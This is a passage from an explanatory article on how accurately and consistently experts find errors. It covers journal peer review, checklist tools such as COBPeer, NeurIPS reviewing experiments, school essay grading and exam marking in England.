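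Fraud is even harder to catch. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Baldwin explains that most scientists assume authors are telling the truth about their experiments, so they don't comb through the data for signs of falsification. Voicing a suspicion is also risky, because the editor knows who wrote the report and a junior scientist may worry about appearing petty or malicious.

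Baldwin's example is a 2014 study in *Science* by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, on changing people's minds about gay equality. It passed peer review, and nobody noticed a problem until a graduate student tried to use the same survey methods. Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which reviewers had uncovered fraud before publication, though she thought it had probably happened in private. In the comments below the interview, several readers said it had. One, who works in research integrity, mentioned reviewers who spotted duplicated images and references to papers that do not exist. These anecdotes don't give a detection rate, but they help explain the lack of known cases, since journals rarely announce that they have rejected a fraudulent manuscript.

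Better access to data would make some fraud easy to find. After a *Lancet* study claiming that common painkillers could protect against oral cancer turned out to be fabricated, the journal's editor, Richard Horton, told the BBC that peer review was good at picking up poorly designed studies but "not designed to pick up fabricated research". Gallagher, in *Fraud*, found this too fatalistic. He pointed to a Norwegian newspaper's report that 250 of the study's 908 subjects had the same birthday. Only two or three people in a group that size would be born on any given date by chance.

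Anyone who sorted the patients by birthday would have noticed, but medical papers do not normally list birthdays, so a reviewer would have needed the data file and a reason to look through it. Gallagher wanted journals to do this kind of checking themselves, as the *Journal of Cell Biology* already did by screening accepted papers for manipulated images.

### Whether peer review has failed

Richard Smith, the former *BMJ* editor, and Drummond Rennie, a longtime editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, are among peer review's best-known critics. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni goes further and wants to abolish it. In an essay that Elton quotes, he calls peer review a "failed experiment" because it does not catch bad research and keep it out of print. He wants scientists to post their papers online and let readers find the problems.

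The critics can accept what historians have found about the Royal Society and still object, because people today rely on peer review as a check, whatever its purpose was in 1832. Journalists and politicians treat a peer-reviewed result as more trustworthy, and scientists need peer-reviewed publications for their careers. If reviewers miss most of the serious errors in a manuscript, that trust is at least partly misplaced.

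The presumption of honesty also does not excuse most of what reviewers missed in the planted-error trials. An honest researcher can randomise patients badly or draw a conclusion that the results do not support, and a reviewer can see both mistakes without the raw data. Horton said peer review was good at catching mistakes of this kind. Yet about two thirds of the reviewers in Baxt's trial failed to notice that the conclusions were unsupported.

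Defenders of refereeing can reply, much as Greenhalgh did, that editors never asked for a complete list of errors. Baldwin's history partly supports this defence, because learned societies adopted refereeing to avoid embarrassment and left authors responsible for their own claims. But her remarks on honesty are about fraud, and she says that almost everyone now expects peer review to keep bad science out of print.

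Elton defends peer review on other grounds. The public sees the errors that reviewers miss but almost never the ones they catch, and nobody has measured how much harm the caught errors would have done. Catching a quarter of all errors might save later researchers years of wasted work, or might make hardly any difference. He also doubts that open comment would do better. When researchers announced online that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, many laboratories dropped other work to test it, although experts almost unanimously thought the claim was junk from the start. This is a fair argument for asking experts early, but it does not show that journal review is the best way to do so.

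Reviewers rarely have what they would need to find fabricated data, so the defenders have the better case there. The critics are more persuasive about flaws visible in the manuscript. About 40% of Baxt's reviewers recommended accepting or revising a paper with ten major errors, so those reviewers failed even at the older, more modest job of saving a journal from embarrassment.

### Reviewing as usual and looking only for errors

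How many errors experts find when they review in the usual way is a different question from how many they could find if an editor asked them only to look for errors. An error gets into a report only if the reviewer examines the relevant passage closely, recognises the problem and decides to mention it. The detection rate is the product of three shares:

$$\text{detection rate} = \text{share examined} \times \text{share recognised} \times \text{share reported}$$

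A skilled but hurried reviewer might closely examine the passages containing 60% of a paper's errors, recognise 70% of the errors in those passages and report 70% of the errors she recognises. Her detection rate would be about 29%, close to the lowest average for major errors in the *BMJ* trial. A more patient but less skilled reviewer would also detect about 29% if he examined the passages containing 90% of the errors, recognised 36% of the errors in them and reported 90% of those he recognised.

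Now suppose an editor asks both to check every passage and list every error they find. If their skill stays the same, her rate could rise to 70%, while his could not exceed 36%. In the planted-error trials, the researchers saw only the finished reports, so they could not have told these two reviewers apart. The 70% figure also assumes that errors in the passages she used to skip are no harder to recognise than the others, which may be too optimistic.

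Referees' reports from the Royal Society suggest that referees' effort depends on what they are asked to do. According to an article about the Society's archive, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The early history of peer review* (2024), in 1877 Robert Clifton wrote a 24-page report on two optics papers and apologised for it. When the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin reviewed a paper by Francis Crick and James Watson on the structure of DNA, she answered a series of yes-or-no questions and added one comment, which suggested touching up the photographs to remove the reflections of some chairs. Louisiane Ferlier, who works on the Society's digital archive, says in the article that standard questions greatly reduced the time and effort reviewers put in.

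The form was not the only influence on the length of reports. Ferlier notes in *Referee Reports* that they still ranged from a bare yes or no to a full examination after the Society introduced a printed sheet in 1898. Hodgkin's brevity is also no evidence that she missed anything, since she may have checked the argument thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

A reader deciding how far to trust a published paper needs the detection rate under ordinary reviewing, while an organisation that hires experts specifically to find mistakes needs to know how they perform when that is their only task. Some journals already give specialist reviewers a narrower job, such as checking the statistics. But people who know that their job is to find errors may also wrongly object to more passages, so anyone testing them this way should also measure the false-alarm rate.

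## Training, checklists and specialist reviewers

If reviewers miss errors because they lack skill, journals could train them or choose different people. If the task is too broad, narrowing it should help the same reviewers catch more errors. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly at medical journals.

### Gaps that survive ordinary review

Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, studied how many naturally occurring faults, rather than planted errors, peer review corrects. They examined 93 reports in the BMC series of medical journals, which publish every version of a paper along with the reviewers' comments. Pairs of researchers compared the first and last versions of each report using CONSORT, a standard checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain.

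Most of the items missing from the first version were still missing from the last:

| Item | Reports without it at first | Reports that added it | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 | 24% |
| How they concealed upcoming treatment assignments | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 19% |
| How they calculated the sample size | 41 | 9 | 22% |
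| Important harms | 62 | 2 | 3% |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 | 51% |

These shares are only a rough guide to what reviewers noticed. Authors ignored some requests, and the journals usually did not publish comments from their academic editors. Reviewers mentioned registration for 11 manuscripts, but authors added it to 22, so at least half of those additions had another cause. A missing item also doesn't always mean the research was flawed, since a team can randomise patients properly but forget to explain how.

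The study also gives some idea of how often reviewers offer bad advice, which the planted-error trials did not measure. Hopewell and colleagues sorted the comments on each manuscript by topic and judged 28 of the 161 resulting sets (17%) harmful. More than half of the harmful sets asked for unplanned analyses, which can turn up chance findings. Authors filtered out little of the bad advice, complying with 26 of the 28 harmful requests and 117 of the 133 helpful ones. Hopewell and colleagues suspect that authors complied with the harmful requests to improve their chances of publication.

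### Readers told to look for contradictions

The simplest way to narrow the task is to tell people to look for errors. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 people, ranging from medical students to professors, a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure. They asked them to examine its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that cannot both be true. The report contained 39. In one, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. In another, the report listed check-ups for patients who had already died or dropped out.

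On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. The best found 26. Inexperience and haste only partly explain these results. Half the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes, but readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%.

Although the researchers had asked readers to find errors, only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies when questioned afterwards. Others had looked for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients, which is closer to how people normally read a trial report. Asking people to find errors therefore does not guarantee that they will examine every passage that could contain one.

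Some people do much better at this task. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports and a senior scientist reviewed their findings. Together the four confirmed 479 discrepancies, and each of the three had found about 46% of them on average. This overstates their detection rate, because it leaves out any discrepancies that all four missed. But even if they had missed as many as they found, the average would be 23%, about five times the figure for Cole's readers. The scientists took a median of 23 minutes per report, which was not much longer than Cole's readers took. However, they had 100 reports to practise on, and their reports were different from the ones Cole's readers checked, so the gap does not show how much practice alone would help.

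### What training achieved

In the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. On the next test paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 (35%) and 2.96 (33%) of the nine major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13 (24%).

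Six months after the training, the researchers could no longer find a clear benefit. The gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed mainly because the untrained group did better. Judging by the overall average for the third paper, the trained reviewers still found slightly more than three major errors, about the same as before, so they may not have forgotten what they learned.

Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76% for the untrained group). The trial included no sound papers, so this could mean that training made reviewers harsher rather than better at judging papers. Training did not significantly change the time reviewers spent on a paper, which averaged 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 109 for untrained reviewers (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*).

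Other attempts at training were less successful. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers liked the workshops but did not write better reviews afterwards, and sending them written feedback with the editors' scores did not help either. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned 50 new reviewers to receive either the journal's standard materials alone or the same materials plus a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. The mentors read the same manuscripts and discussed them with the new reviewers by phone or email.

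Editors rated the mentored reviewers' reviews 3.5 out of 5 on average and the other reviewers' 3.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. Houry and her colleagues suggest that teaching people to review well would require prompt, detailed feedback, which few journals have the resources to give.

Bruce and colleagues combined the results of five comparisons, involving 616 reviewers, and found that training did not improve the quality of reviews. This is weak evidence about whether training helps reviewers find errors, because the individual results varied a lot, most of the trials lost many participants, and the outcome was an overall quality score rather than a count of errors. The two measures can differ. In the *BMJ* trial, the self-taught group found clearly more errors than the untrained group,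 but its quality score was only 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale, too little to matter to an editor.

Choosing more qualified reviewers does not look like an easy alternative. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who would write good reviews.

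Longer courses might work better, but the evidence is less rigorous. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* describes a course of about 18 weeks in which doctoral students reviewed real *BMJ* manuscripts with experienced mentors. The study compared the students' reviews before and after the course, so it cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of practice.

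### Nine specific questions

A French-led team, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), changed the task much more in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT. The manuscripts were the original submissions of papers later published in 24 journals.

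COBPeer covers eight areas of reporting, such as randomisation and harms, and breaks each into specific details. The reader records whether the manuscript gives each detail, and an area counts as incomplete if any detail is missing. For a ninth question, the reader compares the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, with the one in a public registry. Researchers who switch outcomes after seeing the data can present a disappointing trial as a success. The team asked readers to finish within 30 minutes but did not time them.

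For comparison, the team used the reports that the journals' own reviewers had written before the study began. Each manuscript had 2.5 reviewers on average, and they got credit for a problem if any of them had raised it. The reference standard was the agreed verdict of two people experienced in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. These two marked an area as incomplete only if the gap would hinder such a review.

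The 119 manuscripts gave 1,071 items to judge, of which 421 were inadequate and 650 were adequate. The table gives the overall rates and those for five of the nine areas:

| Area | Detection rate with COBPeer | Detection rate in usual review | False-alarm rate with COBPeer | False-alarm rate in usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine areas | 84% | 19% | 37% | 20% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
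| Random sequence | 76% | 34% | 15% | 23% |
| Concealed assignment | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Harms | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers were about as likely to complain about an adequate item as an inadequate one. Of their 211 complaints, 80 (38%) were right, and random complaints would have been right about 39% of the time. However, nobody had asked them to check these nine areas, and the study did not assess the rest of their comments.

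With COBPeer, readers caught 272 more problems than the usual reviewers and raised 110 more false alarms, or about 2.3 more problems and 0.9 more false alarms per manuscript. They detected 84% of the problems with a false-alarm rate of 37%, and 59% of their complaints were right. Complaining more often would not alone have produced this result. If the usual reviewers had also flagged a random 80% of the items they passed, both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate would have risen to 84%.

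In some areas, though, much of the gain came from readers flagging problems more often. They marked the reporting of harms as incomplete in nearly every manuscript, whether it was or not, so their 97% detection rate means little. Registration is much easier to judge, because a manuscript either gives the details or leaves them out. Many of the false alarms probably arose because the tool counted a single missing detail against an area, even when the systematic reviewers considered the reporting adequate without it. Chauvin and his colleagues asked the systematic reviewers to recheck the 372 items behind both groups' false alarms, and the reviewers changed their minds about only eight.

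The harm from a false alarm also depends on the question. An author who receives an unnecessary request for detail can add a sentence. A mistaken claim that the authors switched their primary outcome is more serious because it suggests misconduct, so an editor would need to check it before passing it on. COBPeer readers wrongly reported a switch in 23% of the manuscripts that had none.

The study is strong evidence that experienced reviewers could have caught many more of these problems, since beginners caught them quickly. It is weaker evidence about why the experienced reviewers missed them. The COBPeer readers had training, a tool and only one job, and they knew they were in a study. Because the researchers changed all of these at once and did not randomly assign people to the two methods, the effect of each is unknown. Most of the problems were missing information, which a reader can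 find without judging whether the research makes sense.

### Adding a statistician or suggesting a checklist

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial of two changes to peer review at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*: adding a statistical reviewer and giving clinical reviewers a reporting checklist. Each of the 129 manuscripts went to two clinical reviewers and was randomly assigned to one of four groups, which received the statistical reviewer, the checklist, both or neither. Two assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript was in, scored its first and final versions on 36 aspects of quality, for a total of 36 to 180 points.

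Manuscripts' scores improved by 5.5 points more with an added statistical reviewer (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and by 0.9 points more with a suggested checklist (interval −0.3 to 2.1). The manuscripts started at an average of 84.5 points, so even those reviewed by a statistician remained far from the maximum.

Manuscripts reviewed by a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reader. But many of the largest gains were in quantitative methods and study design, where a statistician's knowledge should matter most. The trial did not count how many errors the statisticians found or how many of their criticisms were wrong.

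The checklist and COBPeer were tested very differently, so the checklist's weak result may not conflict with COBPeer's. *Medicina Clínica* enclosed the checklist with a letter and never asked reviewers whether they had used it, whereas COBPeer readers had to answer every question. A later trial added a separate review based on reporting guidelines. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the results suggested a small improvement in the papers but were not conclusive.

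### The largest gain and its cost

COBPeer produced by far the largest difference in detection, with a rate of 84% against 19% in usual review. In the *BMJ* trial, the rate was 33% to 35% with training and 24% without it. The gains are not strictly comparable, because the two studies counted different kinds of fault and only the *BMJ* trial assigned people at random. Still, the COBPeer difference is so large that a lack of skill alone is unlikely to explain the low rate in usual review, especially since the readers who did better were beginners.

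However, the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 37%, and each manuscript took an extra person up to half an hour. That is much less than the nearly two hours that *BMJ* reviewers spent on a test paper, but it would be in addition to the usual review. Hopewell and her colleagues took only 15 to 20 minutes to check a report against CONSORT, and they suggest that a trained editorial assistant could do this before the paper goes to reviewers.

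This approach works only for faults that someone can describe in advance. COBPeer's nine questions don't cover whether the conclusions follow from the results, so a reader could answer them all correctly and still miss the unsupported conclusions that most of Baxt's reviewers overlooked.

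## How consistently and how accurately experts grade

Chauvin and his colleagues could count both missed problems and false alarms because they had a reference standard for every question. Most studies of grading have no such standard, so researchers can measure only how consistently graders mark the same work. Where work can be clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics, researchers can also measure accuracy.

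### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which two graders give the same mark. In the 2011 US national writing assessment, agreement was between 55% and 59% on 10 of the 44 items and between 60% and 69% on the other 34, according to NCES, the federal agency for education statistics. Such figures are hard to interpret alone because graders who give one mark most of the time will often agree by chance.

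An experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, shows how to correct for luck. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
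| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74.1%. But each rejected about three quarters of the papers, so they would have agreed often even without reading them. If both had picked papers at random, at the rates in the table, they would both have accepted 6.9% and both have rejected 54.5%. That makes 61.3% agreement by chance, after rounding. Cohen's kappa compares how far the graders got above chance with how far they could have got:

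$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} \approx 0.33$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the graders agreed no more often than chance would predict.

The correction matters most when graders rarely give one of the verdicts. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, reviewers could flag any paper for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets agreed on 95.6% of papers because both left most of them unflagged, but kappa was only about 0.11. UC Davis' *English 10 Rubric Implementation* cites a widely used guide that describes values from 0 to 0.2 as slight agreement.

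### Two committees for the same paper

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 experiment. They picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned two copies of each to separate reviewers and separate area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews and recommend a decision. The committees did not know that a second copy existed.

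In 2021, the two committees reached different decisions on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. In 2014, the committees had disagreed on 25.9%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals of 19% to 33% for 2014 and 20% to 26% for 2021, so there is no clear sign that the disagreement rate changed, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

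The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, before either committee had decided. Excluding those papers raises disagreement to 26.6% and lowers kappa from 0.34 to 0.31. Both committees would probably have rejected most of them, so the fairer figure lies between the two rates. Some authors also wrote detailed replies only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have increased disagreement.

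Few of the disagreements seem to have been about serious errors. Beygelzimer and her colleagues asked the area chairs of the 203 papers, and the more senior chairs above them, to read the other committee's reviews. The researchers received comments on 99 papers. In 48% of responses the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the methods that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers for what they considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted them. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

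Four of 203 is a small share, but the count excludes lesser errors and any fatal flaw that both committees missed. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that experts disagree about which papers a conference should accept, but weak evidence about how many errors they miss.

### One essay and many marks

Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott ran the best-known early experiments on school grading. In 1912 they sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers and analysed 142 replies. The marks, out of 100, spanned 37 points for one paper and 44 for the other. The student's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other graders failed it.

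Starch and Elliott expected mathematics teachers to be more consistent. When they repeated the experiment with a mathematics script in 1913, the marks varied even more widely, according to a review by Meadows and Billington. They suggested that some teachers had marked the script down for its poor appearance while others ignored it, and that the teachers came from schools with different standards. According to *What We Know About Grading*, the teachers disagreed about a single answer roughly as much as about the whole exam. Even in mathematics, how many marks a partly correct answer deserves and whether neatness counts are matters of policy.

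In a third experiment, marks for a history exam varied more than marks in either of the other subjects. Starch and Elliott concluded that the examiner and the method of examination, rather than the subject, caused the variation.

Almost a century later, Brimi, a high school teacher in Tennessee, repeated the English experiment in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011). The graders were teachers from a single school district who had all received at least 16 hours of training on the same seven traits of good writing, such as organisation and word choice. He asked them to build a 100-point rubric from these traits and grade a student's essay arguing that abortion should be illegal.

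Seventy-three teachers marked the same essay out of 100. Their marks ranged from 50 to 96, with an average of 81 and a standard deviation of 9.6. On the district's scale, 10 teachers gave the essay an A, 18 a B, 30 a C, 9 a D and 6 an F. Two teachers picked at random from this group would have given it the same letter grade only 26% of the time.

The standard deviation is a better summary than the range, which depends on the two most extreme graders and tends to widen as more people take part. Brimi chose an essay with clear strengths and clear flaws, on a subject that may have swayed some graders. A wide spread remained after the training, but he had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have had some effect.

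Some of the teachers noticed the same features as the others but disagreed about whether they were faults. Several took marks off because the student did not state her thesis at the start, though Brimi considers this a sensible technique for a controversial topic. One saw her use of "you" as a main reason to fail the paper.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging helps when graders' differences are independent. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all graders share and a part particular to one grader. The correlation *r* between two graders' scores, measured over many pieces of work, is then the shared part's portion of the total variance, and the particular part accounts for the other 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* independent graders leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the particular part by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

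$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It predicts how strongly the average of one group of *k* graders would correlate with the average of another group of the same size. If *r* is 0.5, two graders give a reliability of 0.67, three give 0.75 and ten give 0.91. The second grader adds 0.17 and the third only 0.08. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007) cites a 1971 study of exam marking by Lucas that found the same pattern, with the greatest improvement coming from adding a second marker.

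The formula fails if graders influence one another. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a similar model to about 6,000 NeurIPS scores. After they allowed for some reviewers being harsher than others, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the particular part 1.27, which makes *r* about 0.50. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

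Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.55 as consistent with the 0.50, but the 0.50 applies to a pair of single reviewers, not to two averages. One possible reason the 0.55 is not higher is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved towards each other's scores, which would make their scores more alike without adding independent judgment. Huang describes this problem in the public scores of another conference, ICLR, where reviewers can revise their scores after discussion. Huang's model, which simulates a second committee from such scores, predicted 21.9% disagreement for a conference like NeurIPS 2021, well below the 26.6% that the experiment found among papers with a decision.

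### Exam marking in England

Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, has studied consistency on a much larger scale. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017. Most came from GCSEs and A levels, which students usually take at 16 and 18. Nearly every record compares an examiner's mark for an answer with the "definitive" mark that senior examiners had agreed in advance.

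The team used these records to estimate how likely a student was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. The probability ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of receiving that grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

To get from marks to grades, the researchers measured how much examiners' marks for each question differed from the definitive mark, then added up the variances of these differences. If an exam has 25 questions and the standard deviation on each is 1 mark, the standard deviation of the total is √25 = 5 marks rather than 25, because generous marks on some questions offset harsh marks on others. This assumes that the differences on separate questions are independent, which is reasonable for most of these exams because exam boards usually distribute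 the questions separately rather than sending a whole script to one examiner.

The effect of 5 marks on a grade depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are. A student whose definitive total is in the middle of a grade will receive that grade about 68% of the time if boundaries are 10 marks apart, and about 95% of the time if they are 20 marks apart. A student whose definitive total is right at a boundary has only about an even chance of receiving the definitive grade in either case. A low probability of receiving the definitive grade can therefore result from closely spaced boundaries as well as from inconsistent examiners. Examiners also have less room to differ on mathematics papers, which consist largely of questions worth a few marks each with an objectively correct answer, than on essays.

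Some headlines about these findings claim more than the findings support. One example is *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by HEPI, a British think tank on higher education. Sherwood writes in *Exam marking consistency* that with a reliability of 50% "you might as well toss a coin" to decide whether a grade is definitive. A coin toss would predict whether a given grade is right as well as any other guess, but examiners still do better than picking grades at random, because there are more than two grades and a random grade would match the definitive one far less than half the time.

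Calling a grade "wrong" also assumes that each answer has only one right mark. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that some answers have several legitimate marks, and that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if they could count all of them. Ofqual (2019) tells exam boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another when they review a script. A student may still fairly complain that her grade depended on which examiner she got, even if no examiner made a mistake.

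Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that in summer 2025 exam boards found marking errors in 198,880 (38.8%) of the 513,045 exam components they reviewed. People requested most of these reviews because a mark looked doubtful, so the error rate among all scripts is probably much lower.

### Mathematicians judging proofs

A mathematical proof is a better test of accuracy than an essay, because a reader can in principle check every step. Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates while they decided whether purported proofs were valid. According to *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians rejected the arguments that contained clear mistakes, while the undergraduates rejected them about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The mathematicians spent more of their time than the students checking whether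 each step followed from the one before, and less on the formulae.

The readers did far better than the journal reviewers did with planted errors, but their task was much easier because they had one question to answer and the mistakes were clear. The result covers only their verdicts, so some may have rejected an argument without finding the real mistake. It also doesn't show how often readers rejected correct arguments.

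Inglis and Alcock also included arguments whose validity was debatable, and the two groups did not differ significantly on these. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) disputes the philosopher Azzouni's claim that mathematicians are very good at agreeing on whether a proof is convincing. It argues that they may disagree because of history, differences in competence or mistakes in the argument. It adds that a proof for an undergraduate course must look very different from one for a conference. If an author leaves out a step that specialists can easily fill in, a strict grader may call the proof incomplete and a lenient one may pass it. Deciding whether either grader made an error requires first deciding how much detail the proof needed.

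### Testing examiners while they mark

Exam boards use answers with agreed marks to monitor examiners as they mark. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the usual method for on-screen marking, called seeding. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose real student answers and agree on a mark for each. The board then mixes these "seeds" at random with the other answers, without telling examiners which they are. An examiner who gives a seed a mark very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may check the examiner's earlier marking.

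Seeds, the answers with agreed marks that are used to check examiners, typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to Rhead and colleagues. The board doesn't count small differences from the agreed mark against the examiner. Cambridge International's *Producing assessments* describes similar checks at another exam board, where examiners must also pass a test on the mark scheme before they start.

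Seeding has an advantage over the planted-error trials in which reviewers knew they were in a study. Examiners know that some answers are seeds but not which ones, so they can't take extra care only with those. However, an examiner may recognise a seed that reappears after feedback, which would make the marking look more accurate than it is.

Seeds are also a weak check on rare mistakes. Suppose an examiner marks 400 answers, 20 of them seeds, and always overlooks a mistake that occurs in one answer in 50. If the board chose the seeds at random, the chance that none of them contains the mistake is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Senior examiners could deliberately choose seeds that contain the mistake, but only if they had anticipated it.

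### When every grader misses the same error

Seeding compares examiners' marks with definitive marks set by senior examiners, who can be wrong themselves. Rhead and colleagues note that if the most common mark for a seed differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. This comparison can't reveal a mistake that the examiners and senior examiners all make.

Suppose a student solves *x*² = 3*x* by dividing both sides by *x* and answers *x* = 3. This loses the solution *x* = 0, so the mark scheme allows 2 marks out of 3. If five graders all miss the error and award 3, their agreement is 100% but every mark is wrong. If one of them is replaced by a grader who notices the error and awards 2, only six of the ten possible pairs agree. Agreement falls to 60%, although the panel now has one correct mark instead of none. If a senior examiner had also missed the error and set the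 definitive mark at 3, seeding would count the only correct mark as wrong.

Kappa doesn't solve this problem. The two graders in the opening example, who checked 100 worked solutions, would have a kappa of about 0.36 if their mistakes were independent. If they made exactly the same mistakes, their kappa would be 1, even though both would miss eight errors. In the Spearman–Brown formula, a shared miss is part of what the graders' scores have in common, so it raises *r* and averaging can't remove it.

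Brimi thought the essay's documentation of sources was obviously flawed, but most of the teachers took nothing off the presentation score for it. They may have overlooked the flaws or thought them too minor to matter.

Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about conferences. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and choose badly. They see some value in disagreement, since a mistake that every committee makes would shut out the same kind of paper each time. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers could be significantly more consistent than human ones, but this may be because they share the same blind spots rather than because they judge better.

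Cortes and Lawrence looked for evidence beyond agreement by comparing reviewers' scores from 2014 with the number of citations each paper had received about seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But citations measure a paper's influence, which can be high even if the paper contains an undiscovered error.

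### What rubrics and comparisons improve

A rubric can reduce disagreement, especially when each item is close to a question of fact, which is one reason mathematics examiners are so consistent. Items such as "organisation" leave more to the grader's judgement. In the UC Davis pilot, pairs of graders using the same rubric had low agreement on most of its criteria. Brimi's teachers had learned the same seven traits but chose their own point values, and one gave only 9 points out of 14 (64%) to work that counted as "effective" on the shared scale.

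Graders can agree more without being more accurate, though. If a mark scheme awards full marks for the correct final answer, graders will all give full marks to a solution that reached it through an invalid step.

In comparative judgment, a grader picks the better of two pieces of work instead of giving each a mark, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a single scale. A common model uses the same formula as the reward models in AI training. This method removes the effect of differences in graders' severity, because a grader who takes 10 marks off everything will still pick the same piece.

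Adjusting scores for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity doesn't remove differences of opinion about individual papers, which were much larger at NeurIPS. In the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted, general harshness or generosity accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, and reviewers' individual opinions of each paper accounted for about 46%. If two reviewers' scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers will agree on which of two papers is better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

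Reviews of real papers give a slightly lower figure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that human reviewers agreed on the better of two papers 61.0% of the time. The researchers built these comparisons from separate reviews, often by different people for each paper, so differences in how harshly reviewers judged still affected the results. They expect this lowered the figure.

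Comparisons also leave out information about errors. If two solutions contain the same mistake, a grader who notices it and one who doesn't may both pick the more clearly written solution, so their choices won't show which of them noticed it.

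## Second opinions in medicine: disagreement and error

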